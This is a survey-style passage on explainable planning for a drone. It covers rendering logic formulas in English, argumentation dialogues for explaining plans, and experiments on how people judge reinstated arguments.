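Calò and colleagues instead simplified formulas using laws of logic that hold in every domain. They started from Ranta's 2011 rule-based translator, which turns formulas of first-order logic (the standard logic of objects and their properties) into English. Ten students who knew logic rated a sample of its output 3.99 out of 5 for comprehensibility and 3.26 for fluency, and suggested changes to 51% of the translations.

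The new system, LoLa, rewrites a formula using logical laws, such as double negation elimination. It translates the different versions into English and keeps the translation with the fewest words. One formula meant that b either is or isn't a cube, and that c is a cube. A near-literal translator put both parts into words, but LoLa removed the first, which is always true, and produced "c is a cube".

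Calò and colleagues tested LoLa on 21 people who had studied logic. Each participant read translations from LoLa, Ranta's system and the near-literal translator, and decided whether a second sentence followed from each one. Participants' accuracy was 16.6 percentage points higher with LoLa than with the near-literal translator. They also did better with LoLa than with Ranta's system, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). They ranked LoLa's sentences as the most fluent and the near-literal ones as the least. Simplification seems to help, but participants often disagreed on the inference questions, and drone operators may know less logic than the participants did.

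Most of the drone's rules are defeasible, and LoLa's laws don't apply to them. In classical logic, "if the drone has a malfunction, it can't reach its base" is equivalent to "if the drone can reach its base, it has no malfunction". But the defeasible rule malfunction ⇒ ¬reachBase doesn't support the second statement. Even where an equivalence holds, rewriting a rule can turn its reason into its conclusion. A program can safely simplify a complicated condition inside a single premise, but it should leave the rule's arrow unchanged.

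### Whether the shortest formula reads best

LoLa looks for short sentences but may miss the shortest version of a formula. *Is Shortest Always Best?* (Calò, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding it would help. Its algorithm always finds the shortest equivalents of a formula in propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The algorithm shortened 680 of 1,092 formulas from a collection of logic exercises, and the average length of all 1,092 fell from 7.1 symbols to 5.5.

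The shortest formula doesn't necessarily give the clearest sentence. Logicians have a symbol for "not both", which makes *p*|*q* shorter than ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q*. But English has no single word for it, so the direct translation is "It is not the case that *p* and *q*", which may be harder to read than "Not *p* or not *q*". Calò and colleagues used this only as an illustration and left the symbol out of their experiment.

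In a later study, 42 people rated translations of 48 formulas for comprehensibility and fluency on a scale from 1 to 7. The three translation systems from the earlier study each translated both the original formulas and the shortest versions of them. Ranta's system with the shortest formulas had the highest averages, 5.19 for comprehensibility and 4.89 for fluency. But LoLa's ratings, even with the original formulas, did not differ significantly from any system's ratings with the shortest ones. A few laws of logic may therefore be enough for a drone's explanations.

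Participants most often blamed ambiguity for low comprehensibility ratings. With the near-literal translator, they cited it 119 times for the original formulas and 39 times for the shortest ones. One confusing sentence began with "If b is a tetrahedron, then b is a tetrahedron", followed by a denial that c is one. Readers could take the denial as part of the "then" clause or as a separate claim. The average rating rose from 2.86 to 4.43 with LoLa's version of the shortened formula, "b is not a tetrahedron or c is not a tetrahedron".

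Shortening helped mainly when the original formula contained repetition or double negatives. The drone's rules contain neither, so shortening them would help little. Some participants rated bulleted lists highly, while others strongly disliked them.

### Wording larger structures

A discussion presents one argument at a time, but a user may want an overview. Cerutti and colleagues distinguish four goals for a text: to present a single argument, to present a whole network of arguments, to explain why an argument is or isn't accepted, and to explain the sets of arguments that a semantics allows. They work through all four with an excerpt from a BBC radio debate about debt. A proof dialogue serves the third goal.

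A single argument can start with its premises or with its conclusion. Cerutti and colleagues put the conclusion first in an earlier system for intelligence analysts because that order suits fast reading. A drone operator with little time would probably also want to hear that airfield A is unusable before hearing why.

When one argument supports another, the program can join them in one sentence. For example, a speaker in the debate claims that a smoothly running economy needs incentives for certain behaviour, and mentions South Korea's incentives for saving. Joining the two statements with "e.g." shows that South Korea is evidence for the general claim, which would be easy to miss if they were separate sentences.

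Arguments also rely on unstated premises. The argument about incentives relies on the premise that such incentives are an established rule. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that a text meant to help people improve their arguments could point out that there is no evidence for this premise, while a report on the debate could state that the argument depends on it. The drone's rule about malfunctions relies on the premise that the fault affects the drone's range. An operator looking for mistakes in the rules would be better served by a text that points out the lack of evidence for this premise.

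To describe a whole network of arguments, Cerutti and colleagues prefer to group arguments that support each other and then introduce the objections with "however", rather than simply list the arguments and their conflicts. They leave open whether to order these groups by length or by the number of attacks on them.

Grouping arguments can also hide who made them. The paper's example groups one speaker's argument with two from her opponent. If an operator has corrected some of the drone's facts, an explanation should distinguish the operator's information from the drone's own readings.

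When a semantics allows several sets of arguments, the text can focus on the arguments that determine which set is chosen. For *Near* and *Long*, it could explain that the choice of airfield depends on whether distance or runway length matters more. Cerutti and colleagues present these ideas as research questions and did not test the texts on readers. Some of their examples sound awkward because they reuse the speakers' original words.

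Long plans also need summaries, because a description of every action, branch and parallel task would become a list of lists. The Aberdeen team suggested starting with a general statement, for instance that many actions must happen in parallel, before giving details. Their prototype also let users filter the plan, so that the written summary covered only the parts they selected. During a flight, the prototype described only the current action.

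### Language models as writers

A language model could write something like the edited version of the drone's discussion directly from the formal moves. It could choose pronouns, vary the wording and adapt the text to an expert or a beginner without separate code for each task. It might also guess that lowVisA means low visibility at airfield A, so a developer would write fewer phrases. But a model can change the content along with the style, which a template avoids by always giving the same words for the same move.

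Jia (2026), in *FOL2NS*, trained the language model T5 to translate logical formulas into English, using 3,625 pairs of formulas and sentences. On pairs held back from training, the best version scored 0.67 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the wording matches a reference sentence. Jia also generated 3,071 new formulas, some with several layers of "all" and "some". The model's sentences for these were nearly always grammatical, but fewer than half of the examples Jia reports kept the full logical structure. The model also often treated "either but not both" as an ordinary "or".

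One of these formulas means that if something has an office, then every chef either doesn't live in the zone or isn't thoughtful. A chef could then live in the zone or be thoughtful, but not both. The model wrote that the chef "neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful", which is a much stronger claim. It also added that the office was in a building. In another example, the model turned the same formula into a sentence about a chef who has an office, lives in a zone and is thoughtful, with no "if" or "not".

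T5 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so Jia's results can't show how often a current model would make such mistakes. The formulas were also random and sometimes made little sense. But the sentences read smoothly, so an operator who sees only the English would have no reason to suspect an error.

If the model also chooses which reasons to mention, it may include irrelevant ones. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) gave models maths problems in which about half of the starting statements were irrelevant, and more than half of the models' intermediate conclusions were unnecessary for the answer. The models were least efficient when the irrelevant statements mentioned the same people or things as the question. The paper tested reasoning rather than wording, but a similar problem could arise with a drone's knowledge base, which contains many facts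 about the same airfields. It seems safer to let the game choose the arguments and have the model only word them, one move at a time.

### Checking the English against the formal move

Suppose a model words the drone's third move as "A isn't usable, because visibility there is low." The sentence seems complete even though it leaves out the drone's premise that A has no instrument landing system. An operator who knows that A has one would not learn which fact to correct. If the model added strong winds as a reason, the operator might accept the decision because of something that played no part in it.

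One way to catch such errors is to have a second program, which has no access to the original move, translate the sentence back into symbols. The controller then checks whether the type of move, the conclusion, the premises, the negations and the type of rule all match those of the original move. If anything differs, the operator gets the literal template instead. The check must compare the premises individually, since a sentence with the right conclusion and the wrong reason would be an unfaithful explanation.

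The controller can do this check by comparing symbols directly, because a move contains only a few known ones. It doesn't have to decide whether any two first-order formulas are equivalent, which no program can do in every case. The harder problem is that a second language model may make the same mistake in reading the sentence that the first made in writing it. A rule-based parser is more predictable, but it would reject many natural sentences that its grammar doesn't cover.

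Scores that measure similarity to a reference sentence are a poor substitute for human judgment. In Jia's data, "Some acts prevent harm" scored only 0.62 because the reference had "harmful things", although the difference hardly matters. Leaving out a "not" can also be a one-word change, but it reverses the meaning. In the LoLa experiment, Calò and colleagues found no correlation between three automatic scores and how well people understood the sentences. The 2023 experiment found weak correlations with people's ratings. Evaluation is also a central concern of Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026).

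### From the operator's English to a formal move

The Aberdeen prototypes produced English but accepted only symbols from the user. A language model could translate a question such as "Why aren't we going home?" into a query about flyBase, and it can recognize many wordings that the developers never listed. The program by Bowers and colleagues already uses a language model similarly to turn a user's description of a rule into a formal rule.

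Translating the operator's words into formal queries and moves is easier to check than translating the other way, because the program can list all the possible queries and moves. After the drone's opening claim, the operator has only two legal objections, *A-not-B* and *Base-not-B*. The model must match the operator's words to one of them or report that neither fits. The program can then repeat its interpretation in template English, for instance "You are asking why the drone should not fly to its base", and wait for the operator to confirm it.

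The model needs the option to report that a reply fits no legal move. For example, "But A is normally fine" matches no defeat in the graph. If the model had to choose a legal move, it might treat the remark as an objection about the base, or even as a concession. It would be more honest to tell the operator that the drone has considered this point and ranked it lower.

The most harmful mistake is to record a concession the operator didn't make. An operator who says "OK, but what about the fog?" may only be acknowledging the last answer. If the program records this as CONCEDE, the drone can win the discussion even though the operator never agreed. The game's soundness still guarantees that the drone's argument is accepted under the semantics, but the record of the operator's agreement would be false. The program should ask for explicit confirmation before it counts a remark as a concession,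 even though this makes the conversation a little longer.

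## Other dialogues for explaining plans and agent behaviour

A proof dialogue shows the operator whether the drone's rules support its action against the objections in the graph. The operator may also want to know whether the whole plan can work, whether another plan would have been better, or why the drone didn't do what the operator expected. Researchers have designed other dialogues to answer these questions. Several use the same theory of arguments and defeats, but a successful dialogue proves something different in each.

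### Whether a plan can work

The argument *Fly-B* concerns a single choice point and takes the rest of the plan for granted. Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, proposed arguments about the plan as a whole. They used argument schemes, which are templates for arguments with slots for the details, and critical questions, which are standard objections to arguments of a given form. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, then turned a revised set of schemes into a dialogue between a planner and a user. The user has four questions, and the planner has one kind of answer to each:

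| User's question | Planner's answer |
|---|---|
| Is it possible for the plan to be a solution? | Each action can start in the state that the previous one leaves behind, and the goals hold at the end. |
| Is it possible to execute this action? | The action's preconditions hold in the current state. |
| Is it possible to have this state? | An earlier action in the plan produces it. |
| Is it possible to achieve this goal? | An action in the plan leads to a state in which the goal holds. |

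The user has to start with the first question. After that, the user can return to any of the planner's answers and question the actions, states or goals in it, but can't ask the same thing twice.

Suppose the drone's plan is to take off, fly to the target area, take photographs, fly to airfield B and land. The operator asks whether this plan can be a solution, and the planner gives its summary of the whole plan. The operator then asks whether the landing is possible. The planner answers that the drone has to be at a landing site to land, and that it will be at airfield B by then. The operator asks how it can be there, and the planner answers that the flight from the target area takes it there.

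If the operator stops at this point, the explanation counts as acceptable. If the operator asks every possible question and the planner answers them all, the plan is also valid. If the planner can't answer one of the questions, the plan is invalid. The dialogue always ends, because a plan has a limited number of parts and the operator can't repeat a question.

Mahesar and Parsons also claim that the planner's summary argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the plan is valid. In the graph, each question defeats the answers it challenges, and each new answer defeats the question it responds to. In their proof, they note that every question about a valid plan has an answer. This doesn't show that the summary argument is in the grounded extension, because answers could support each other in a circle. A graph with just the four general questions and the four general answers would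 have an empty grounded extension, since all eight have a defeater.

The claim does hold if every action and every state has its own argument. The preconditions of the first action depend only on the initial state, which Mahesar and Parsons assume the user accepts, so nothing defeats the argument for that action. This argument defends the argument for the state the action produces, which defends the argument for the next action, and so on to the end of the plan. Mahesar and Parsons also call the dialogue sound, but they mean only that both players make legal moves, which is a much weaker property than the soundness of a proof dialogue.

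A valid plan may still be a poor choice. If airfield A were usable, a plan to land there would also be valid, and the planner could defend it just as well. The dialogue doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so it can explain the output of many different planners, but it doesn't explain why a planner chose one valid plan over another.

The operator may also find it hard to learn why an action is in the plan. In the 2020 scheme for actions, the conclusion was that the agent *should* execute an action because it achieves a goal, but in the 2021 scheme it is only that the agent *can* execute the action. The operator therefore has to work backwards from the goals to find out what an action is for.

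Finally, Mahesar and Parsons assume that the user believes only what the planning model contains, so an operator who has just heard that airfield B is closed has no move for saying so.

### Building the plan out of arguments

In Mahesar and Parsons' dialogue, an invalid plan can fail at the first question, because the planner can't truthfully give the summary. The user then learns that the plan is invalid but not which action is at fault. Fan (2018), in *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-based Argumentation*, offers an explanation for this case and also uses the arguments to find the plan.

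In assumption-based argumentation, arguments rest on rules and assumptions, and every attack is directed at an assumption. Fan fixes the number of steps in the plan and translates the planning problem as follows:

- Each possible action at each step is an assumption, for example that the drone flies to airfield B at step 4.
- Any other action at the same step attacks it, so the plan can have only one action per step.
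- An unmet precondition also attacks it. The program assumes that a precondition is unmet until it can prove the opposite.
- A fact carries over from one step to the next unless an action changes it.
- The main argument is that the plan reaches the goal, and it rests on the chosen actions.

Fan's two theorems state that a plan of the chosen length exists if and only if the argument for the goal belongs to a related admissible set. "Related" means that every argument in the set helps to defend the goal. The actions assumed in this set make up the plan. Fan only sketches the proofs.

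The explanation is a dispute tree, in which two fictitious roles, a proponent and an opponent, exchange arguments. The user plays neither role. Suppose the proponent claims that the drone can finish its mission by flying to airfield A at step 4 and landing at step 5. The opponent objects that the drone could fly to B at step 4 instead, and the proponent repeats that it flies to A. The opponent then objects that landing at A requires good visibility, which nothing in the model establishes. The proponent has no reply, so the plan is invalid, and the unmet visibility requirement explains why.

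Fan's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between rods and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The invalid plan moves the small disc to an empty rod and then puts the large disc on top. The opponent objects that the large disc isn't smaller than the one below, and the proponent can't answer.

The proponent's reply about step 4 is a weak explanation, because a user who asks why the drone didn't fly to B learns only that it flew to A. Flying to A and flying to B defeat each other, as *Near* and *Long* did, and an admissible set can defend either one just by including it. The grounded semantics would accept neither if both were possible, so it wouldn't suit this method. Fan left to future work the questions of why one plan is better than another and why no plan can reach a certain goal.

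Fan's translation treats preconditions more strictly than the drone's own rules, which assume airfield A is usable unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Under the translation, the drone would have to prove that A is usable before it could plan to land there. This seems the safer default for a landing site.

The trees also grow quickly. In one of Fan's examples, the plan has only two moves, but the main argument is open to 11 kinds of objection. Most of them concern points that no user would doubt, such as whether an empty rod is empty.

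### Choosing between plans when goals and norms conflict

To explain why an agent preferred one workable plan to another, a dialogue needs to include what the agent gave up. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues consider agents that have several goals and are subject to norms. A norm is an obligation or prohibition with a deadline, and it comes into force when the agent does a certain thing.

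Each plan has its own graph, with one argument for the plan, one for each of the agent's goals, and one for each norm that the plan brings into force. The argument for a goal defeats the plan's argument if the plan doesn't achieve that goal, and the argument for a norm defeats it if the plan violates that norm. Arguments for conflicting goals and norms also attack each other, and the agent's preferences determine which of these attacks are defeats. A plan is justified if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, so the argument for each goal it misses or norm it violates must be defeated by the argument for a goal or norm it satisfies.

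In their example, an employee wants to go on strike, submit a report and get a certificate. She can't do the first two together, because she has to be in the office to submit the report. If she takes company funding, she must attend a meeting. If she takes a theory test, she must attend an interview, which can clash with the meeting and matters more to her. If she takes maternity leave, she may not go to the office, but submitting the report matters more to her than this rule. Shams and colleagues compare four plans:

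| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | report | none | not justified |
| 2 | report, certificate | meeting | justified, joint best |
| 3 | report, certificate | meeting, ban on going to the office | justified |
| 4 | strike, certificate | meeting | justified, joint best |

Plan 1 breaks no norms, but it isn't justified because the employee has no excuse for missing the certificate. The agent compares the justified plans by its preferences first. If these don't settle the comparison, the best plans are those that achieve the most goals and, if there is a tie, violate the fewest norms.

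Shams and colleagues explain a plan with the Socratic game for the preferred semantics. If M defends plan 2, S asks why the argument for the strike is out, and M answers that the argument for the report is in. S then asks why the obligation to attend the meeting is out, and M answers that the obligation to attend the interview is in. S has no more questions, so M wins in five moves. This plan could not be accepted under the grounded semantics, because the arguments for the strike and the report defeat each other.

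Shams and colleagues prove that the accepted conclusions never contradict each other. The labelling rules also imply that whenever a plan's argument is labelled "in", the arguments for all the goals the plan misses and all the norms it violates are labelled "out".

But M could also win the game for plan 3. Plan 2 ranks above plan 3 because it violates one norm instead of two, and the agent does this counting outside the graph. Since every plan has a separate graph, a game about one plan can't show how it compares with another. Plans 2 and 4 tie, so nothing explains a choice between them. A drone that had to choose between photographing the whole area and obeying a noise curfew might be able to win the game for either decision.

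### When the user and the agent know different things

An operator may find a good plan puzzling because the drone has information the operator lacks. One remedy, from research on planning for human users, is model reconciliation. The agent compares its own information with its model of what the user knows, then gives the user the information that makes its plan understandable. It does this in a single message, and the explanation may fail if the agent's model of the user is inaccurate.

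Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, replace the single message with a dialogue, so the agent no longer needs a model of the user. In their design, DR-Arg, the agent has one knowledge base and the user has another, which contains what the user thinks the agent knows. There are four moves:

- **query**: the user asks for the agent's argument for a claim. The first query is about the decision, and later ones are about premises of the agent's arguments.
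- **support**: the agent gives an argument for the claim.
- **refute**: either player gives a counterargument, which may use the other player's earlier statements.
- **understand**: a player has no further argument or question. The dialogue ends when the user makes this move.

Vasileiou and colleagues chose "understand" instead of "agree" because they want the user to see why the agent made its decision, even if the user still disagrees with it. The arguments are proofs in classical logic, without defeasible rules.

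Suppose the operator queries the flight to airfield B. The drone supports the flight by saying that it has a malfunction and that a malfunction requires it to land at B. The operator refutes the claim of a malfunction, because data on the ground show all systems working. The drone has no counterargument and plays "understand", and the operator also plays "understand".

This dialogue counts as a success in DR-Arg, although the drone would have lost a proof dialogue that ended with an unanswered objection. Success means that the decision follows from the user's knowledge base after the user adds premises from the agent's arguments and drops any earlier beliefs that conflict with them.

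Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends successfully. Dialogues end because the knowledge bases are finite, the players can't repeat themselves, and "understand" is available when no other move is. They succeed because the decision follows from what the agent knows, so the agent has an argument for it, and a user who adopts the argument's premises can derive the decision. The proof of success therefore doesn't depend on how good the user's objections were.

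This happens in their worked example, where the agent can't answer the user's last objection and the user then gives up the rule that objection relied on. The result makes sense if the update concerns only what the user thinks the agent knows. The operator now understands that the drone is flying to B because it believes it has a malfunction, and can still be sure that the drone has none. But nothing in the dialogue corrects the drone's belief. In the Aberdeen software, the operator could have deleted the false fact and the drone would have reconsidered.

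Vasileiou and colleagues use the similarity of the two knowledge bases, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a rough measure of understanding. In the worked example, the dialogue raises the similarity to 0.90 and a single message raises it to 0.50, because the dialogue transfers the premises of three arguments and the message transfers those of only one. In a test with random knowledge bases of about 80,000 formulas, dialogues took 95 to 155 moves, which is far too many for an operator during a flight.

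The user and the agent can also disagree about what happened. Dennis and Oren's 2022 design addresses such disagreements for belief-desire-intention agents, which choose plans from a library according to their beliefs and goals. The user and the agent each have a trace, an ordered record of events, and they reveal their traces to each other until they find the first difference.

Suppose the operator and the drone agree that the drone took off, reached the target area and took the last photograph. The operator's next entry is the flight back to base, but the drone's next entries are a malfunction warning and its flight to airfield B. The warning is the first difference between the two accounts, and it explains why the drone flew to airfield B instead of back to base.

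The participants in this exchange compare two traces without arguing for or against anything, and there is no graph to compute. If both traces are finite and use the same terms, comparing them from the start will reveal either the earliest difference or that there is none. If the log is complete, the agent's trace also records what happened in the agent, which makes it a better starting point for a faithful explanation than reasons somebody wrote down afterwards.

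However, a trace doesn't show whether the agent chose well. If both traces contain the warning and the operator still thinks the drone should have gone home, comparing them further won't help, and the operator needs a dialogue about reasons. The method also requires users to have a fairly definite idea of what happened or should have happened, which a new operator may lack.

### Looking for an answer together

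In the dialogues between an agent and a user described so far, the agent has already chosen its answer. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game for an earlier stage, when several experts are still looking for an answer. The experts can be people, programs or both. The game is a form of inquiry, a type of dialogue in which nobody is presumed to know the answer beforehand.

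The first speaker presents observations, a verdict, advice and any concerns. The others can add their own, agree, or make one of three requests. They ask for an explanation if they accept a claim but don't see why it is true, a justification if they doubt it, and a clarification if they don't understand a term. An operator who asks "Why airfield B?" could want an explanation or a justification, and a system that distinguished the two could give a more useful answer. The game has no move for simply disagreeing, so participants who object have to ask for reasons or put forward an alternative.

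In the paper's invented example, a doctor attributes a patient's fatigue, weight gain and drowsiness to depression. A second doctor asks for a justification. A third suggests an underactive thyroid instead, citing the patient's dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The first doctor accepts that this might be right, and they then discuss which blood tests to order.

The program keeps a shared store of agreed statements. A statement enters the store when another participant agrees with it, and leaves if somebody asks for an explanation or justification. At the end, the program also adds everything that nobody challenged, unless it conflicts with another statement. Shaheen and colleagues show how this can go wrong. The first doctor advises a test for the hormone T3 and the second agrees, so the test enters the store, but the third doctor thinks it unnecessary. The test leaves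 the store if she asks why it is necessary, but if she only argues against it, it stays there even when the others accept her argument and no longer want the test.

Shaheen and colleagues don't prove any properties of the game, and they leave for future work the question of whether it always ends. The rules require statements to be relevant but not to follow from what the experts know, so agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is correct.

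The game also doesn't explain anything to an outside user. Shaheen and colleagues suggest passing the agreed statements and the reasons for them to a second dialogue, with the patient or the physician in charge. This resembles the Aberdeen project's original idea of retelling an argument between agents to the user. For example, weather, maintenance and navigation agents could choose a landing site by arguing about it, and their argument could then be retold to the user. The retelling would be faithful only if the agents had stated their real reasons, because the record contains only what they said.

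### The designs compared

An operator could use several of these dialogues in turn. They could compare traces to find the malfunction warning, use a proof dialogue to see why the warning rules out the base, and then ask critical questions to check that the drone can complete the rest of its plan. A developer would have to make sure that all three dialogues used the same facts, since the designs represent knowledge differently. The table includes the Grounded Discussion Game for comparison.

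| Design | Question answered | Source of the arguments | User's powers | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Discussion Game | Is the argument for this action accepted? | strict and defeasible rules | object, concede, retract | The agent has a winning strategy if and only if the argument is in the grounded extension. |
| Critical questions (Mahesar and Parsons) | Can this plan work? | actions, preconditions and goals in the planning model | ask four kinds of question | The dialogue ends, and the plan's argument is accepted if and only if the plan is valid. |
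| Assumption-based planning (Fan) | Which plan reaches the goal, or why does this one fail? | the planning model, translated into rules and assumptions | read the finished dispute tree | The argument for the goal is acceptable if and only if a plan of the chosen length exists. |
| Goals and norms (Shams and colleagues) | Is this plan defensible despite the goals it misses and the norms it breaks? | the agent's goals and the norms the plan brings into force | ask why each objection fails | Accepted conclusions never contradict each other. |
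| DR-Arg (Vasileiou and colleagues) | How does the decision follow from what the agent knows? | two knowledge bases in classical logic | query, refute, say "understand" | Every dialogue ends, and the user can derive the decision after adopting the agent's premises. |
| Trace comparison (Dennis and Oren) | Where do the user's and the agent's accounts first differ? | none; the participants compare records of events | reveal own trace, learn the agent's | Comparing finite traces in order finds the first difference if there is one. |
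| Experts' Dialogue Game (Shaheen and colleagues) | What should the group recommend? | each expert's own knowledge | full participation for experts, none for outside users | none |

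## Whether people judge arguments as the theory does

In the drone's ten-move discussion, the rules require the operator to concede *Fly-B* after giving up both objections to it. A real operator might go along with every step and still think the drone should fly home. If people don't accept the arguments that the semantics accepts, the drone can win the discussion without convincing the operator.

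Researchers have often assumed that people judge arguments as the theory predicts. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren pointed out in *Formal Argumentation* in 2014 that hardly anyone had tested this "intuitively obvious" claim. Most tests so far concern reinstatement, in which an objection defeats an argument, which becomes acceptable again when another argument defeats the objection.

### Simple and floating reinstatement

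In simple reinstatement, a single reply defeats the objection and nothing defeats the reply. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, used everyday examples such as this one:

- *First argument*: there is no electricity in the house, so all the lights are off.
- *Objection*: there is a working portable generator in the house, so there is electricity.
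- *Reply*: the generator's fuel tank is empty, so it isn't working.

The chain of *Base*, *Fault* and *Sensor* has the same form. The grounded and preferred semantics both accept the first argument and the reply, and reject the objection.

In floating reinstatement, two replies each defeat the objection but also defeat each other. Suppose the first argument is that Stephen is not guilty and should go free, and the objection is that somebody saw him at the crime scene. One reply is that he was having dinner with his family at the time, and the other is that he was at a stadium watching football with friends. The replies defeat each other because he can't have been in both places.

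The drone's argument *Land* was in the same position, with *Circle* as the objection and *Near* and *Long* as the two replies. Again, every preferred extension contains *Land*, while the grounded extension contains none of the four arguments.

### How far a reply restores confidence

Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six sets of arguments like the one about the generator. They saw the first argument alone, then with the objection, then with the reply as well, and each time rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

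The first argument's average rating was 5.9 alone, 4.0 with the objection, and 5.2 after the reply was added. All three differences were statistically significant. People therefore reinstate arguments, but only partly. Neither semantics predicts the remaining loss of 0.7 points, because under both the first argument is equally acceptable with a defeated objection or with none.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection makes people think of others. Another possible reason is that the replies were too weak. When 18 other people rated the objections' conclusions, the replies lowered the ratings only from 5.1 to 4.1. The middle of the scale is 4, so the replies left these people undecided about the objections.

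A second experiment compared simple with floating reinstatement, using 47 people in two groups. Confidence recovered about equally in both. In the floating group, whether participants thought one of the two replies was better made no significant difference. These results favour the preferred semantics over the grounded one, although with such small groups the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

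Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software arguing with people may do better not to mention an objection, even one it can answer. This is good advice for persuading people, but a program that has to explain a plan should not follow it, because an operator who never hears about the malfunction warning may be more confident in the drone's plan and less able to find a mistake in it.

*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, 2021) repeated the first experiment online. The 103 people who finished rated the first argument 5.61 on average when it stood alone and 5.21 after the objection and the reply, so the incomplete recovery seems to be real.

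They also tested whether presenting the arguments gradually caused this result. A second group saw all three arguments at once and gave an average rating of 5.12, which was not significantly different from the first group's 5.21. A third group first read general versions of all the arguments, for example that a car stops if its battery isn't working. Their ratings still fell, even though they already knew what kind of objection to expect. These results count against the idea that a surprising objection reminds people of other objections.

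### One-way and two-way attacks

Participants may also have had a different graph in mind from the one the researchers intended. Rahwan and colleagues assumed that the reply about the empty fuel tank defeats the objection, but not vice versa. But someone who is sure that the generator works could take that as a reason to doubt the claim that it doesn't. Nothing in the text indicates which claim is more reliable.

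Cramer and Guillaume, in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, note that nobody had systematically studied how one-way attacks in the theory relate to ordinary language. In their pilot studies, 27 students and 14 specialists in argumentation judged the sets from Dubai. Only 17% of students and 44% of specialists saw the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way. Most participants thought the arguments attacked each other.

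If all the attacks in the generator example are two-way, the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, one with the first argument and the reply, and one with only the objection. A reader who sees the arguments this way has good reason to be less confident in the first argument than before, so the incomplete recovery might be consistent with the theory.

This could also happen in a conversation with the drone, because the operator never sees the rule strengths that make an attack one-way. When the drone answers "It can't reach its base, because it has a malfunction", an operator may take the answer as one side of an unresolved dispute.

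### Which semantics predicts people's answers

In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tried to avoid this problem by using only argument sets that their pilot participants had mostly understood as intended. They gave these sets to 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers in a group of three to five, and then gave a final answer, which was the only one used in the analysis.

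In simple reinstatement, most students accepted the first argument and the reply and rejected the objection. Floating reinstatement was the more informative test because the two semantics disagree there about the first argument and the objection. In one set of arguments, an old encyclopaedia says that amylase is an enzyme, and a later article denies it. Two more recent studies correct the article but disagree about whether the enzyme is biologically active. The table shows how often each semantics predicted the students' answers about the first argument and the objection.

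| Subject of the arguments | Preferred | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| Precision of a calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The difference is large, but each row comes from only 20 students in five discussion groups. Members of a group had just tried to agree with each other, so their answers were not independent. The enzyme example also makes the preferred verdict easy to accept, because amylase is an enzyme according to both recent studies, which differ only on a side issue. By contrast, a juror who heard Stephen's two incompatible alibis might reasonably become suspicious. Rahwan and colleagues quote the logician Horty, who reported in 2002 that most people he had shown another floating example distrusted its conclusion, although he had done no formal survey.

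In a third graph, three replies defeat each other in a ring, and each also defeats the objection. Both the grounded and the preferred semantics leave the first argument undecided. CF2, a less common semantics, accepts it because CF2 picks the largest conflict-free sets within a loop without requiring them to defend themselves. CF2 predicted 56% of the answers about the first argument and the objection, the other two semantics predicted 12%, and the remaining 32% fitted none of the three. Only 25 students saw this graph, all with the same set of arguments.

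Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of “Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks”*, then turned to more complicated graphs because earlier studies had used only a few very simple ones. In one example, islanders make conflicting claims about where a treasure is and whom to trust. Cramer (2020), in *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies*, gives some of the results. In floating reinstatement, 55% of participants accepted the first argument, down from 83% in the 2018 study. In a graph with loops of two and three arguments, the preferred semantics accepts the last argument, but no participant did; 72% were undecided and 28% rejected it.

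The preferred semantics therefore doesn't always predict people's answers better than the grounded one. However, some of the apparent support for the grounded semantics, which is more cautious, may come from people who answered "undecided" because they had lost track of the arguments.

The choice of semantics makes no difference to the drone's 12 arguments. But with *Near*, *Long*, *Circle* and *Land*, the results suggest that many operators would accept *Land*, while a drone using the grounded semantics would not defend it, so those operators would find the drone too cautious.

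Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against changing a theory of good reasoning merely because people reason differently. People are often bad at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody rejects probability theory because of that. But explaining a drone's choices still requires knowing where listeners are likely to disagree with the drone, whoever is right.

### Background knowledge

In the 2018 study, one argument about a news report was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. This argument was accepted under both semantics after the reply, but only 40% of the students accepted it. Another 40% rejected it, probably because they found the story hard to believe.

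An earlier experiment in the SAsSy project found signs of this effect. For *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014), Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren wrote eight short texts by hand, two for each of four topics: a weather forecast, a political debate, the purchase of a used car, and a romantic relationship. They based the texts on a formal system by Prakken and Sartor that can represent arguments about preferences.

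In each base case, two sources contradict each other and there is a reason to trust the second one more. For example, one broadcaster forecasts rain, and another that is known to be more accurate forecasts clouds without rain. The formal system accepts the second source's claim.

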